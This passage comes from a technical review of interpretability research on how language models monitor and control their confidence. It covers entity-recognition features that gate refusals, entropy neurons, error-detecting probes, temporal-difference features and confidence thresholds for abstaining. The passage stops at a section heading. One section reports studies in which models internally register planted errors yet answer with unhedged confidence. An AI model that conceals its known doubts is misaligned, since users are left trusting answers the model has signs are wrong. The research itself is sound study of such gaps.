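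Each attention head scores every available position and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function. If the name scores 2 and the only other position scores 0, the head takes 88 percent of its information from the name. If the name's score drops to 0, that share falls to 50 percent.

In Gemma 2, the attention heads that retrieve facts gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the "unknown" direction reduced this weight even for known names, and steering with the "known" direction increased it. The directions therefore serve for control as well as monitoring, because they regulate how much information about the subject reaches the answer.

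This makes the refusals harder to interpret. The model may refuse because later layers treat the "unknown" feature as a signal of missing knowledge, or because the feature blocks facts from reaching the end of the prompt and the model then lacks the information to answer. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by adding the "unknown" direction while holding the attention weights at their original values. If the model still refused, blocking the facts could not be the whole explanation.

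### A refusal that recognition switches off

Anthropic's researchers described a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. According to a summary in the forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, the model's refusal pathway is active by default, and features for known entities suppress it.

A default refusal is not the same as an alarm that goes off at unfamiliar names, though both produce the same behaviour on most questions. Let K and U be the activity of the "known" and "unknown" features, each 0 or 1, and suppose the model refuses when its refusal score is above 0.5. The two designs are

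default refusal: score = 1 − K

alarm: score = U

If exactly one of the features is active, both designs predict the same behavior. If neither is active, a model with the default design refuses and one with the alarm design answers. In Gemma 2 2B, steering with the "unknown" direction had a much larger effect than steering with the "known" one, which fits the alarm design better. But a model could combine both designs, and comparing steering effects can't show which it uses because the two directions may need different steering strengths. Names that activate neither feature would be a better test.

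Some false answers may arise because familiarity with a subject switches off a model's default refusal, even when the model does not know the particular fact requested. Suppose a model recognises the name of a minor novelist but has not learned where she was born. Recognising the name switches off the refusal, and the model then produces a plausible birthplace. Anthropic's researchers propose that this error often causes such false answers.

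*entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* used transcoders to extend the tests to languages other than English, and one result illustrates how recognizing an entity differs from knowing facts about it. In Arabic, Gemma 2 2B confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering still worked on this wrong answer, so the mechanism evidently doesn't depend on whether the model's knowledge is correct. The post also found shared entity features across layers 4 to 10, whereas Ferrando and colleagues had found that recognition peaked around layer 9, so the signal may build up over several layers.

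Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) includes a small case study in which a model responds "I don't know" to a question it can answer correctly. Researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku to act as a preschool student and asked it for the square root of 27. The model replied that it did not know and suggested playing with blocks. Without that instruction, or when told to act as a graduate student, it gave the correct answer, 3√3.

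Features related to young children and a feature for hard problems both activated the "I don't know" pathway. The difficulty feature was also active when the model played a graduate student, but it did not cause a refusal in that role. It was inactive for the square root of 25, which the model answered even when playing a preschooler. Increasing the feature's activity on that question made the model more likely to refuse as the preschooler.

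This comes close to testing whether the signal and the policy can be changed separately. Changing the persona altered the response to a difficulty signal that was present under both personas, and changing the signal altered the response while the persona stayed the same. However, Anthropic presents the results as preliminary, and they come from one persona and a few prompts. They also show that the difficulty feature is active under both personas, but not that it has the same value.

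The case study suggests that a probe trained on questions a model declines could partly detect the policy for refusing rather than a lack of knowledge, if some of those refusals come from a role or an instruction.

### Entropy neurons

Recognition features act in the middle layers, but a model can also adjust its confidence in the final layer. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the final feed-forward network that earlier researchers had named entropy neurons. Training normally discourages large weights, but these neurons have large output weights and little direct effect on the logits. This suggested that they act indirectly.

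The route runs through layer normalisation, a step that transformers apply before computing the logits. In its simplest form, it is

LN(x) = (x − m) / s

where m is the average of the numbers in the vector x and s is their standard deviation. Vectors of different lengths therefore come out at about the same length. An entropy neuron uses this as follows:

- The neuron adds a large vector to the residual stream, in directions that the output matrix barely reads.
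- This makes the residual-stream vector longer, so layer normalisation divides it by a larger number.
- The division shrinks the rest of the vector, including the part that determines the logits.
- The logits become smaller by roughly the same factor, and softmax turns them into a flatter distribution.

Suppose the part of the vector that the output matrix reads has length 3, and the neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length becomes 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². After normalisation, the part that the output matrix reads is 3/5 of the size it would have been without the neuron. If the logits of three tokens would have been 4, 2 and 0, they become 2.4, 1.2 and 0.

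| | First token | Second token | Third token | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.44 |
| After | 71.8% | 21.6% | 6.5% | 0.75 |

In theory, the order of the tokens stays the same, but in a real model it can change slightly because these directions have a small effect on the output matrix's results.

Stolfo and colleagues split the output matrix of the smallest GPT-2 into 768 independent directions and measured how strongly the matrix responds to each. The response drops almost to zero for roughly the last dozen, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those directions. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in models from four other families, including the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2.

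They also used a form of mediation analysis. They set each neuron to its average activity and measured the change in the model's loss, then repeated this while holding the divisor in layer normalisation fixed. If a neuron's effect on the loss is 0.05 normally and 0.01 with the divisor fixed, 80 percent of the effect passes through the divisor. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons.

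For steering experiments, it matters that an entropy neuron can change the model's confidence considerably in a single step, even though multiplying the neuron's direction by the output weights would show almost no direct effect.

Stolfo and colleagues describe a second group, token frequency neurons, which change a model's confidence by moving its output towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in its training text. They do this by changing the logits directly. When a model is uncertain, its predictions tend to resemble those frequencies. One such neuron in Pythia 410M lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens, because the model otherwise predicts them more often than they occur.

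### Why a model would lower its own confidence

Training penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a neuron lowers the probability of a correct prediction from 0.99 to 0.95, which raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.05. Suppose it also raises the probability of the correct token from 0.0001 to 0.001 when the model makes a confident mistake, which cuts the loss from 9.2 to 6.9. The neuron lowers the average loss if more than about 1 in 57 of these predictions is a mistake.

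When Stolfo and colleagues prevented the activity of the strongest entropy neuron in the smallest GPT-2 from rising above average, the model's loss fell slightly on tokens it predicted well and rose on its confident mistakes. In one example, the neuron limited the loss when the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" as the next token.

To get a clearer view of what activates the neuron, Stolfo and colleagues took passages of 100 tokens and wrote each one twice in a row. The second copy is easy to predict because of induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current text and predict what came next. The model's entropy fell on the second copy, as expected, but the neuron became more active and kept the entropy from falling further. Holding the neuron at its average activation from the first copy reduced the entropy by up to 70 percent more.

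They then disabled three induction heads by making them attend only to the first token of the text. The entropy neuron's activity dropped almost to its level on the first copy. Disabling just one of these heads caused much of this drop. The neuron therefore seems to respond to a signal that the text is repeating.

### Removing layer normalisation

If entropy neurons work through layer normalisation, they should stop working without it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed layer normalisation from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced its changing divisor with a fixed number, one part of the model at a time, and continued training so that each model could adapt. The models predicted text almost as well as before.

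Setting the three strongest entropy neurons to their average activity increased the loss in GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the model without layer normalisation. This usefully confirms that the neurons act through layer normalisation, but the result was nearly inevitable. The second model divides the residual stream by a fixed number, so a vector that the output matrix maps almost to zero can't change the logits by making the stream longer.

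The modified model was also more confident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose to 0.034. The paper gives the original model's error as 0.0019, but the confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020, so the intended value is probably 0.019.

Losing the entropy neurons probably explains only part of the increase in confidence. Baroni and colleagues think the increase is too large for this loss alone to explain, and suggest that other parts of the model may also have worked less well on inputs of more variable size. Ordinary further training, with layer normalisation still in place, also weakened the entropy neurons. Switching off only these neurons in the original model and measuring its calibration would give a cleaner estimate of their contribution.

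### Measuring uncertainty or setting it

Entropy neurons clearly help set a model's output confidence, but the evidence that they measure uncertainty is much weaker. In repeated text, the strongest one was most active when the model was most certain, so treating higher activity as a sign of more uncertainty there would be backwards. Induction heads partly drive this neuron, and they detect repetition in the text rather than uncertainty about what comes next.

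In Nelson and Narens's terms, the neuron looks more like part of the control process, and any monitoring must happen earlier. The neuron could still carry some information about the model's reliability, since it helps most on confident mistakes. Researchers could test this by comparing its activity on right and wrong predictions made with the same initial confidence.

*Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction* is a clearer example of setting uncertainty without measuring it. Researchers gave several open models a choice between two options with no correct answer and told them to make their output as certain or as uncertain as possible. Several models could shift their entropy in the requested direction, and did so better when the instructions were more explicit. The researchers could also change the entropy without such instructions by steering the models' activity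 along a direction they had found.

There was no correct answer for the models to know or be ignorant of. The direction reflects how spread out the output should be. Adding it to the model's activity changes the entropy of its answers, so it would still pass a common test for an uncertainty signal. A steering experiment that measures only entropy therefore cannot show that a direction represents uncertainty. Output entropy has the same problem as a readout, because it depends on both the evidence for each answer and any adjustment the model makes afterwards.

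### Reusable directions in Llama-3.3-70B

A general signal of uncertainty should be useful for more than choosing the next token. In 2026, *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* tested whether the model uses one set of directions for several purposes. The researchers found directions in the residual stream that tracked how evenly the model's logits were spread over the options of factual multiple-choice questions. They then tested the same directions on other datasets and in two other settings, one where the model stated its confidence and one where it decided whether to delegate the question.

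The directions transferred to the new datasets and to both settings. This is evidence of a shared signal, because a direction that reflected only the format of the original questions should not have transferred. The transfer doesn't show that the signal is second-order in Fleming and Daw's sense, though. The researchers defined uncertainty by the model's support for its own answers, so a first-order estimate that later computations reuse would give the same result.

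Steering along the directions changed how often the model delegated, but ablating them had a weaker and more selective effect. The paper concludes that the directions are sufficient to influence delegation but not uniquely necessary for it. The model may also encode the same information elsewhere, or delegation may depend partly on other factors, such as a question's topic or apparent difficulty.

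A third possibility is that steering makes the model delegate simply by promoting the words for that choice, since the directions also came to favour output related to abstention. Researchers could reduce this problem by labelling the choices with arbitrary letters and swapping the letters between trials. A direction that only promotes certain words should then lose its effect.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* compared the confidence that Llama-3.1-8B stated with its uncertainty over the answer options in a separate run. The two agreed better than chance even before the model had any training beyond text prediction. Interventions on the relevant directions changed the stated confidence but largely preserved the accuracy of the answers, so the interventions did not simply damage the model.

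That study also used the Delegate Game. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* describes its rules. A model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and the aim is for the team to get as many right as possible. Beforehand, the model sees a record of the teammate's answers and which were correct. A good player delegates when it is less likely than the teammate to be right, so its choice should depend on both its own confidence and the teammate's ability.

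The game could therefore help separate a monitoring signal from a delegation policy in the 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers could give the model the same questions with a weak teammate and then with a strong one. If the uncertainty directions carry a monitoring signal, their activity on each question should stay about the same while the model delegates more to the stronger teammate. If their activity rises with delegation, they at least partly encode the decision to delegate.

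## Error signals in language models

An uncertainty signal can miss a model's confident mistakes. Catching those requires an error signal, but researchers use that term for different things: a sign that a reasoning step is false, a sign that the final answer will be wrong, or the difference between expected and actual reward.

A language model's solution can be wrong even when every equation in it is true. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, their owner eats 3 and bakes with 4, and she sells the rest for $2 each, which earns her $18. Llama-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model, wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. These equations are all true, but the model should not have multiplied by 3. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, found no false equation in 67 percent of this model's wrong solutions, so even a perfect detector of false equations would have missed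 most of them. A false step also doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, since models sometimes backtrack and correct it.

A prediction error is the difference between the predicted outcome and the actual one. It can be large even when nothing has gone wrong, for example when a model predicts 2 points for a choice and gets 9.

### Checking a sum by comparing its digits

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how four small models check a written solution. Each prompt contained a word problem that required adding two single-digit numbers, followed by a solution and the words "The above reasoning is". The researchers looked at whether the model continued with a word such as "valid" or one such as "invalid". They planted a wrong number in the solution's equation, its final sentence, or both.

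Suppose Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. A checker that only compares the digits of the two results would give these verdicts:

| Equation | Final sentence | Digit comparison | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 13 | Jane has 13 apples | Valid | Valid |
| 5 + 8 = 16 | Jane has 13 apples | Invalid | Invalid |
| 5 + 8 = 13 | Jane has 16 apples | Invalid | Invalid |
| 5 + 8 = 16 | Jane has 16 apples | Valid | Invalid |

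The models behaved much like this checker. The next table shows how often each model rejected a flawed solution and also accepted its error-free version. Random guessing would do both for 25 percent of pairs.

| Model | Error in equation | Error in final sentence | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
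| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the parts responsible using a fast approximation to activation patching that estimates how much each connection between components affects the verdict. Fewer than 0.1 percent of the connections were enough to reproduce the models' preference for "valid" or "invalid". Most of the important connections were in the middle layers, at the position of the final number. They involved attention heads that link the digits of the final number to those of the equation's result when the digits match. Bertolazzi and colleagues call these consistency heads. A few similar heads respond to digits that differ.

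They then tested six consistency heads in layers 12 and 13 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B. They ran the model on solutions with the same error in the equation and the answer after it, such as "5 + 8 = 16" followed by "16 apples". They replaced the attention pattern in these six heads with the one from a solution whose error was only in the equation, such as "5 + 8 = 16" followed by "13 apples", and multiplied it by 3.1. The model's accuracy rose well above its original 12.4 percent, and the same method worked in the other three models. They also patched six randomly chosen heads for comparison. They conclude that a few consistency heads can control the model's verdict.

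The patch copied in signs of a mismatch between 16 and 13 that was not in the text the model was given. It did not teach the model to notice that 5 + 8 is not 16, and it would probably make the model reject a correct solution too. Multiplying the pattern by 3.1 also made it stronger than in the run it came from, so the experiment gives clearer evidence that these heads can determine the verdict than of how much they normally contribute.

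When the prompt stopped at "5 + 8 =", all four models gave the right sum every time, mostly using connections in higher layers. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a linear probe could decode the correct sum only in those layers. Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that the error check happens too early in the network to use the sum.

To test this, they added the activity from layer 22 at the first digit of the equation's result to layer 1 at the second digit. In the example, the model has read "5 + 8 = 1" at the first digit and is working out the next one, so layer 22 probably holds a "3". This makes the "3" available early at the second digit, where the text has a "6". Accuracy on errors repeated in both places improved by about 81 percent (presumably percentage points), and accuracy on errors in the equation alone did not fall much. Llama-3.2-3B gained less than the other models.

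This is good evidence that the check can use the correct sum if it arrives in time. Timing may not explain the differences between models, though. The middle layers of Phi-3-Mini, which caught the most repeated errors, carried some information about the correct sum, as the timing explanation predicts. But so did the middle layers of Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, which caught the fewest.

Consistency heads are better described as conflict detectors than error detectors. They respond when two numbers in the text do not match, and repeating the same wrong number creates no mismatch. The results come from small models doing single-digit sums, and larger models may check for errors differently. Researchers have begun to use repeated errors to test models that grade longer solutions. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) replaces every occurrence of the correct final value with the same wrong number,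 so that the reasoning consistently supports the wrong answer.

### Signs of a model's own slips

Bertolazzi and colleagues had models judge solutions built from templates. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) instead tested whether probes could detect errors in a model's own arithmetic. The probes' accuracy was close to chance until about layer 15, then rose to between 80 and 90 percent in the final layers. Probes trained on isolated sums reached up to 85 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, so they had learned more than the format of the training questions.

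The late rise fits with the finding that models work out sums in their higher layers. However, a readout can detect an error even if the network does not represent it as one. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) uses one probe on the final layer to read a column's sum before the carry is added, and another probe to estimate the carry. A program then checks whether the digit the model wrote fits both. For 47 + 38, the digits in the tens column add up to 7 and the carry is 1, so the program flags an error if the model writes 7 instead of 8. The program makes this comparison outside the network, just as a script computed conflict from the outputs of the reimplemented Stroop model.

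### Wrong values planted in earlier steps

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, asked whether a model's activity shows that an earlier step is wrong, and whether the same signal predicts a wrong final answer. They generated 500 problems with two to four steps, covering topics such as percentages, rates and compound interest. From these they built 1,400 partly worked solutions, 500 of them correct and 900 with a wrong value in one step. Later steps followed from the wrong value. The planted errors were of five types:

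- a result that was too high by 1
- a wrong operation, such as adding instead of multiplying
- a wrong unit, such as hours instead of minutes
- a result ten times too large
- a percentage subtracted from 100, such as 70 instead of 30

They tested four models, counted as five because one was run both with and without extended reasoning. For each, they trained linear probes to distinguish correct from corrupted solutions. They then used the same probes to predict failure, defined as a wrong final answer to a problem that the model solved when no error was planted.

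| Model | AUROC, planted error | AUROC, failure | AUROC, planted error, best output measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 | 0.574 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.53 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.993 | 0.47 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B, extended reasoning | 0.989 | 0.50 | 0.694 |

The last column shows the best result from measures of the output probabilities, such as entropy. The models' answers showed almost no sign of doubt. Without extended reasoning, no model hedged in any of its 258 test runs. When asked for a confidence score, the models mostly gave one of two extreme values, and the error rate was about the same for both.

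Goel and colleagues describe this as a model knowing about an error without saying so. The detection result is robust in some respects. It hardly changed when all versions of a problem were kept out of the probe's training data, and a probe trained on four types of error detected the fifth with an AUROC of at least 0.916. But this does not show that the model has an internal mechanism for flagging errors.

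At layer 0, before the network has done any processing, a probe on the last token had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. After one layer, the AUROC was 0.38 to 0.41 higher. Goel and colleagues infer that the signal comes from computation rather than from token identity. However, if every prompt ends with the same token, a layer-0 probe on that token cannot distinguish the prompts, whatever the rest of the text contains.

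A probe on the average over all tokens is more informative than one on the last token, reaching about 0.91 at layer 0 in Qwen2.5-3B. Each vector at that layer depends only on the token's identity, so a list of the prompt's tokens, without their order, was enough to detect most planted errors. The clues might include an extra zero or an unusual unit. Attention in the first layer can copy an average of earlier tokens to the last position, which would explain why the last-token probe jumps to about 0.9 there.

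Most of the signal could therefore come from visible features of the text. The remaining rise, to 0.99 in the middle layers, is more likely to reflect a check of the arithmetic. To isolate that check, researchers could make each number correct in some problems and wrong in others, as 16 is right for 8 + 8 and wrong for 5 + 8. No individual token would then show whether an answer was correct, and a probe could succeed only if the network had related the numbers to each other.

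The failure result, an AUROC near 0.5, does not show that the probe fails to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The probe learned to recognise planted errors and gave nearly all the corrupted solutions a high score, so it had little chance of ranking them by outcome. A probe trained on the outcomes might do better. The paper's formula also counts problems that the model got wrong both with and without a planted error as non-failures. The models solved at most 31 percent of the uncorrupted problems, so these cases must make up most of the comparison group.

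The sample was also small. The published percentages match 86 problems per condition, with Qwen3-4B solving 25 when no error was planted. With at most 25 failures among 86 cases, the AUROC would have a standard error of at least 0.07. These results make it unlikely that this probe strongly predicts failure, but they do not rule out a moderate relationship.

Extended reasoning barely changed detection, but it lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 27.9 to 1.2 percent on corrupted problems and from 29.1 to 12.8 percent on uncorrupted ones. The responses averaged only 90 tokens, which is very short for extended reasoning, so a length limit may have cut some off before the answer.

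### What the three interventions rescued and broke

Goel and colleagues also tried to improve answers by intervening whenever the probe's score passed a threshold. An intervention rescues an answer if it turns a wrong one into a right one, and breaks it if it does the reverse. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B on 65 corrupted problems.

| Intervention | Action | Rescued | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
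| Reprompt | Add an instruction to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Replace prior | Generate the previous step again | 21 | 16 |
| Branch and pick | Sample four versions of the next step and keep the one with the lowest probe score | 4 | 1 |

According to the paper's abstract, reprompting broke about as many answers as it rescued, but on this model it changed nothing. Replacing the previous step worked best on wrong units, where it rescued seven answers and broke one. On percentage errors, it rescued two and broke four. Branch and pick rescued four answers and broke none on Llama-3.1-8B. Goel and colleagues single this out as the safest result, but if rescues and breaks were equally likely, a four-to-nothing split in either direction would occur one time in eight.

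Replacing the previous step also reduced the share of corrupted problems on which the probe raised an alarm, from at least 96 percent to between 32 and 39 percent, but accuracy did not improve by a similar amount. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal isn't the direct cause of wrong answers. The evidence is weak because the intervention changed the text as well as the signal, and these models often failed even when the text was correct. Goel and colleagues do not claim that the network uses the signal, and say that testing this would require changing the activity itself.

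Hegde gives a formula for when acting on an alarm pays off. Let R be the share of flagged wrong answers that a retry repairs, and D the share of flagged right answers that it spoils. Replacing every flagged answer helps only if

share of flagged answers that are wrong > D / (R + D)

In Hegde's experiment, retries repaired 12.3 percent of the flagged wrong answers and spoiled 74.6 percent of the flagged right ones, so they could produce a net gain only if at least 86 percent of the flagged answers were wrong. The detector checked the text and not the model's activity, and 87.6 percent of the answers it flagged were wrong. The 540 retries repaired 58 answers and spoiled 50, a net gain of 8. An accurate detector of planted errors may still fall below 86 percent, because it may flag many solutions whose final answers are right.

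### Predicting that the final answer will be wrong

Probes trained directly on whether a model's final answer is correct can detect errors. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had models solve competition mathematics problems and trained a probe on the activity at the end of each solution. On 200 new problems, the probe predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.956 for Qwen2.5-3B and between 0.72 and 0.85 for four other models. This does not contradict Goel and colleagues' chance-level result, because this probe was trained on the model's own successes and failures.

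Yuan and colleagues interpret the signal as hidden awareness of errors. In a smaller test on Qwen2.5-3B, a probe had an AUROC of 0.79 after the first step of reasoning, while a classifier given only the text of that step had 0.59. But the model's activity at that point also contains information about the question, which the classifier was not given, so the probe could be detecting hard problems rather than errors. A fairer comparison would include the question in the classifier's input.

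Yuan and colleagues' control for difficulty supports this concern. They generated several solutions to each problem and compared the right ones with the wrong ones. On Qwen2.5-3B, the average probe scores differed by 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, far below 0.956. The same conversion gives 0.54 to 0.69 for the other three standard models they tested this way. In a model trained for long reasoning, the difference was slightly in the opposite direction, though only 14 problems had both right and wrong solutions.

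Some information about the particular solution therefore seems to remain, but much of the headline score probably reflects the problem's difficulty. Such a probe can still be useful, for instance to decide when to stop a long chain of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues also tried to improve the reasoning itself by intervening on the signal, but mostly failed.

### Temporal-difference errors in Llama 3 70B

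A prediction error can guide learning even when no answer is right or wrong. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Many such programs keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action, they compute a temporal-difference (TD) error:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. The program then updates its estimate:

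Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

where α is the learning rate. The TD error is positive if things turned out better than expected and negative if they turned out worse.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for this quantity in Llama 3 70B as it played a short game described in text. In each round, the model picked left or right and saw either an apple or an orange, which earned no points. It then picked left or right again and received points. All earlier rounds stayed in the prompt, so the model could learn without changes to its weights.

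Suppose γ is 0.99 and α is 0.1, the values the researchers used. A learner assigns a value of 4 to going left at the start and 9 to the best choice after seeing an apple. It goes left and sees an apple. The TD error is 0 + 0.99 × 9 − 4 = 4.91, so the value of going left rises to 4.49 before the learner receives any points. The learner then makes the best choice and gets the expected 9 points, so the error is 0. If the rules change and it gets only 2 points, the error is −7 and the value of that choice falls to 8.3.

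Llama 3 70B often learned the best strategy, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed around chance. A learner that used TD errors to plan ahead described the larger model's choices better than one that considered only immediate rewards. Demircan and colleagues then matched features to the TD error as follows:

- They recorded Llama's activity just before each choice and trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each of its 80 layers.
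- They fitted a standard reinforcement-learning program to Llama's choices and computed the program's TD error at each step.
- They correlated every autoencoder feature with these errors and selected the best match.

The best feature, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error. Its activation jumped when the rewards or the rules of the game changed unexpectedly. But that correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation, and the researchers chose this feature from a very large number of candidates. The feature could also partly reflect a related quantity, such as the size of the last reward.

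Setting the TD feature to zero made Llama score fewer points and made its choices less like those of a TD learner. As a control, the researchers zeroed the least correlated feature in the same layer, which did not make Llama's choices less like a TD learner's. When they set the TD feature to −10, later layers' features matched the TD errors and learned values less well. The −10 test is weaker because these autoencoders never produce negative values. The control is also weak, because a feature unrelated to the game may be mostly inactive, so removing it would change little.

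Two other tasks gave similar results. Removing four TD features made Llama worse at predicting the moves of a program learning to cross a grid. In the third task, which had no rewards, Llama predicted the next word in a random walk through a network of words. The best possible accuracy was 25 percent, and zeroing one TD feature cut Llama's accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 percent. The correlation with TD errors soon recovered in later layers, so the model probably had another source for this information.

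The TD formulas also suggest a way to separate monitoring from control. The error δ is the signal, and the learning rate α sets how strongly the learner responds to it. Two learners with the same expectations and the same reward have the same δ even if their values of α differ. Demircan and colleagues changed the signal and saw behaviour change, but they did not look for a counterpart to α in Llama. Researchers could test for this separation by telling the model that the game's rules change often, which should make it respond more strongly to each surprise. They could then check whether the TD feature stays the same after the first surprising reward.

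### Later work on prediction errors

Theoretical work has shown that a simplified transformer could carry out this kind of learning. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a result in which suitably chosen weights make each layer perform one round of TD updates on the rewards in the prompt. This result does not show that Llama performs the same computation.

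Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, applied TD errors to mathematical reasoning. They define the value of a partial solution as the chance that the model will reach the right answer from there, which they estimate by letting it finish the solution many times. The TD error of a paragraph is the change in that value, apart from discounting. If 8 of 10 continuations succeed when started before a paragraph and 3 of 10 when started after it, the error is −0.5. In the egg problem, 16 × 3 = 48 would probably get a negative error despite being true, because it makes a right answer less likely.

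Xu and colleagues found that probes could predict both value and temporal-difference (TD) error from a small share of a layer's activations, less than 1 percent for value. They call the units that produce these activations "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons", after brain cells that respond to rewards. They trained the TD error probe only on paragraphs that changed the estimated chance of success by more than 0.3, so it may be less accurate on paragraphs with smaller changes.

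Researchers tested whether value neurons matter by setting the top 1 percent to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 75.2 percent to between 1.2 and 37.0 percent, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left accuracy between 73.4 and 77.0 percent. In the one layer where they compared tasks, zeroing value neurons impaired reasoning much more than factual recall.

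These results do not yet show that the model uses an estimate of its own success. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the selected neurons may overlap with those whose activity is unusually large, and removing such neurons could disrupt the network regardless of what they represent. The damage also has more chances to accumulate over a long solution than over a short factual answer. Zeroing value neurons in early layers made TD errors harder to predict from later layers, but this could reflect either a connection between the two signals or the same general disruption.

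The researchers also used the dopamine neurons to guide a search among possible next steps, but there an added program, not the model, responds to the signal. To test the model's own response, one could alter only these neurons after a bad paragraph and check whether the model becomes more or less likely to backtrack.

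## How confidence drives the choice to answer or abstain

Anthropic's test with the preschool persona changed both a difficulty signal and the model's policy for responding to it, but with only a few prompts. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tried to separate signal from policy, over thousands of trials, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). They tested whether a model decides to abstain by comparing its confidence with a threshold, and tried to change each one separately. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether monitoring and control are separate stages in a language model.

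### The two-stage model

In the first stage, the model forms an answer and a confidence C that the answer is correct. In the second, it compares C with a threshold T:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(T − C)/τ))

When confidence C equals the threshold T, the model abstains half the time. The policy temperature τ sets how sharply it switches between answering and abstaining. The earlier example of separate changeability used the same abstention formula, with τ = 0.1. C is part of monitoring, and T and τ are part of control.

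Kumaran and colleagues offer this as a description of what the model computes and make no claim about which parts of the transformer carry out each stage. Their experiment had four phases.

| Phase | Task | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose one of four answers | Measure confidence |
| 2 | Same questions, with a fifth option to abstain | Find the model's own threshold |
| 3 | As in phase 2, with steering | Change the confidence |
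| 4 | Abstain if confidence is below a stated percentage | Change the threshold |

The 1,000 questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and a language model wrote three wrong options for each. For example, one question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. The researchers analysed GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They also ran Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4 percent of questions in phase 2, so their results apply to models that abstain fairly readily.

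### Why confidence comes from phase 1

The main measure is calibrated confidence, which is the probability the model gives its chosen answer in phase 1, corrected for overconfidence. The researchers make this correction by dividing the logits by a constant that they fit on a separate set of questions, which is 4.1 for GPT-4o. If two options have logits 8.2 apart, the correction lowers the leading option's probability from 99.97 percent to 88 percent.

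Measuring a model's confidence before giving it the option to abstain avoids a circular argument. Once abstaining is an option, its probability and those of the four answers must add up to 1, so a greater inclination to abstain lowers the probability of every answer. For example, a stern warning that tripled the model's odds of abstaining and changed nothing else would make the model look less confident in every answer.

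| | Top answer | Other three answers | Abstain | Top answer's share among the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before warning | 40% | 35% | 25% | 53% |
| After warning | 26.7% | 23.3% | 50% | 53% |

With the warning, the model favours its top answer over the other three as much as it did without it. Anyone who treats the first column as confidence will wrongly conclude that the warning made the model less confident, and will then find that low confidence predicts abstention very well.

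When Kumaran and colleagues used GPT-4o's confidence from phase 1, abstention in phase 4 correlated at 0.63 with the instructed threshold and −0.69 with confidence. When they used confidence from phase 4, the correlations were 0.11 and −0.91. They conclude that phase 4 confidence already reflects the instruction, but the arithmetic in the table would produce much of that pattern by itself.

Phase 1 confidence is only a proxy for whatever the model uses to choose between answering and abstaining in phase 2, because it comes from a different run with a different prompt, and the model's ranking of the answers can change when it is allowed to abstain. Gemma's top-ranked answer from phase 1 was still ranked highest among the four in 78 percent of the phase 2 questions that it answered and 67 percent of those that it declined.

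### GPT-4o's own threshold

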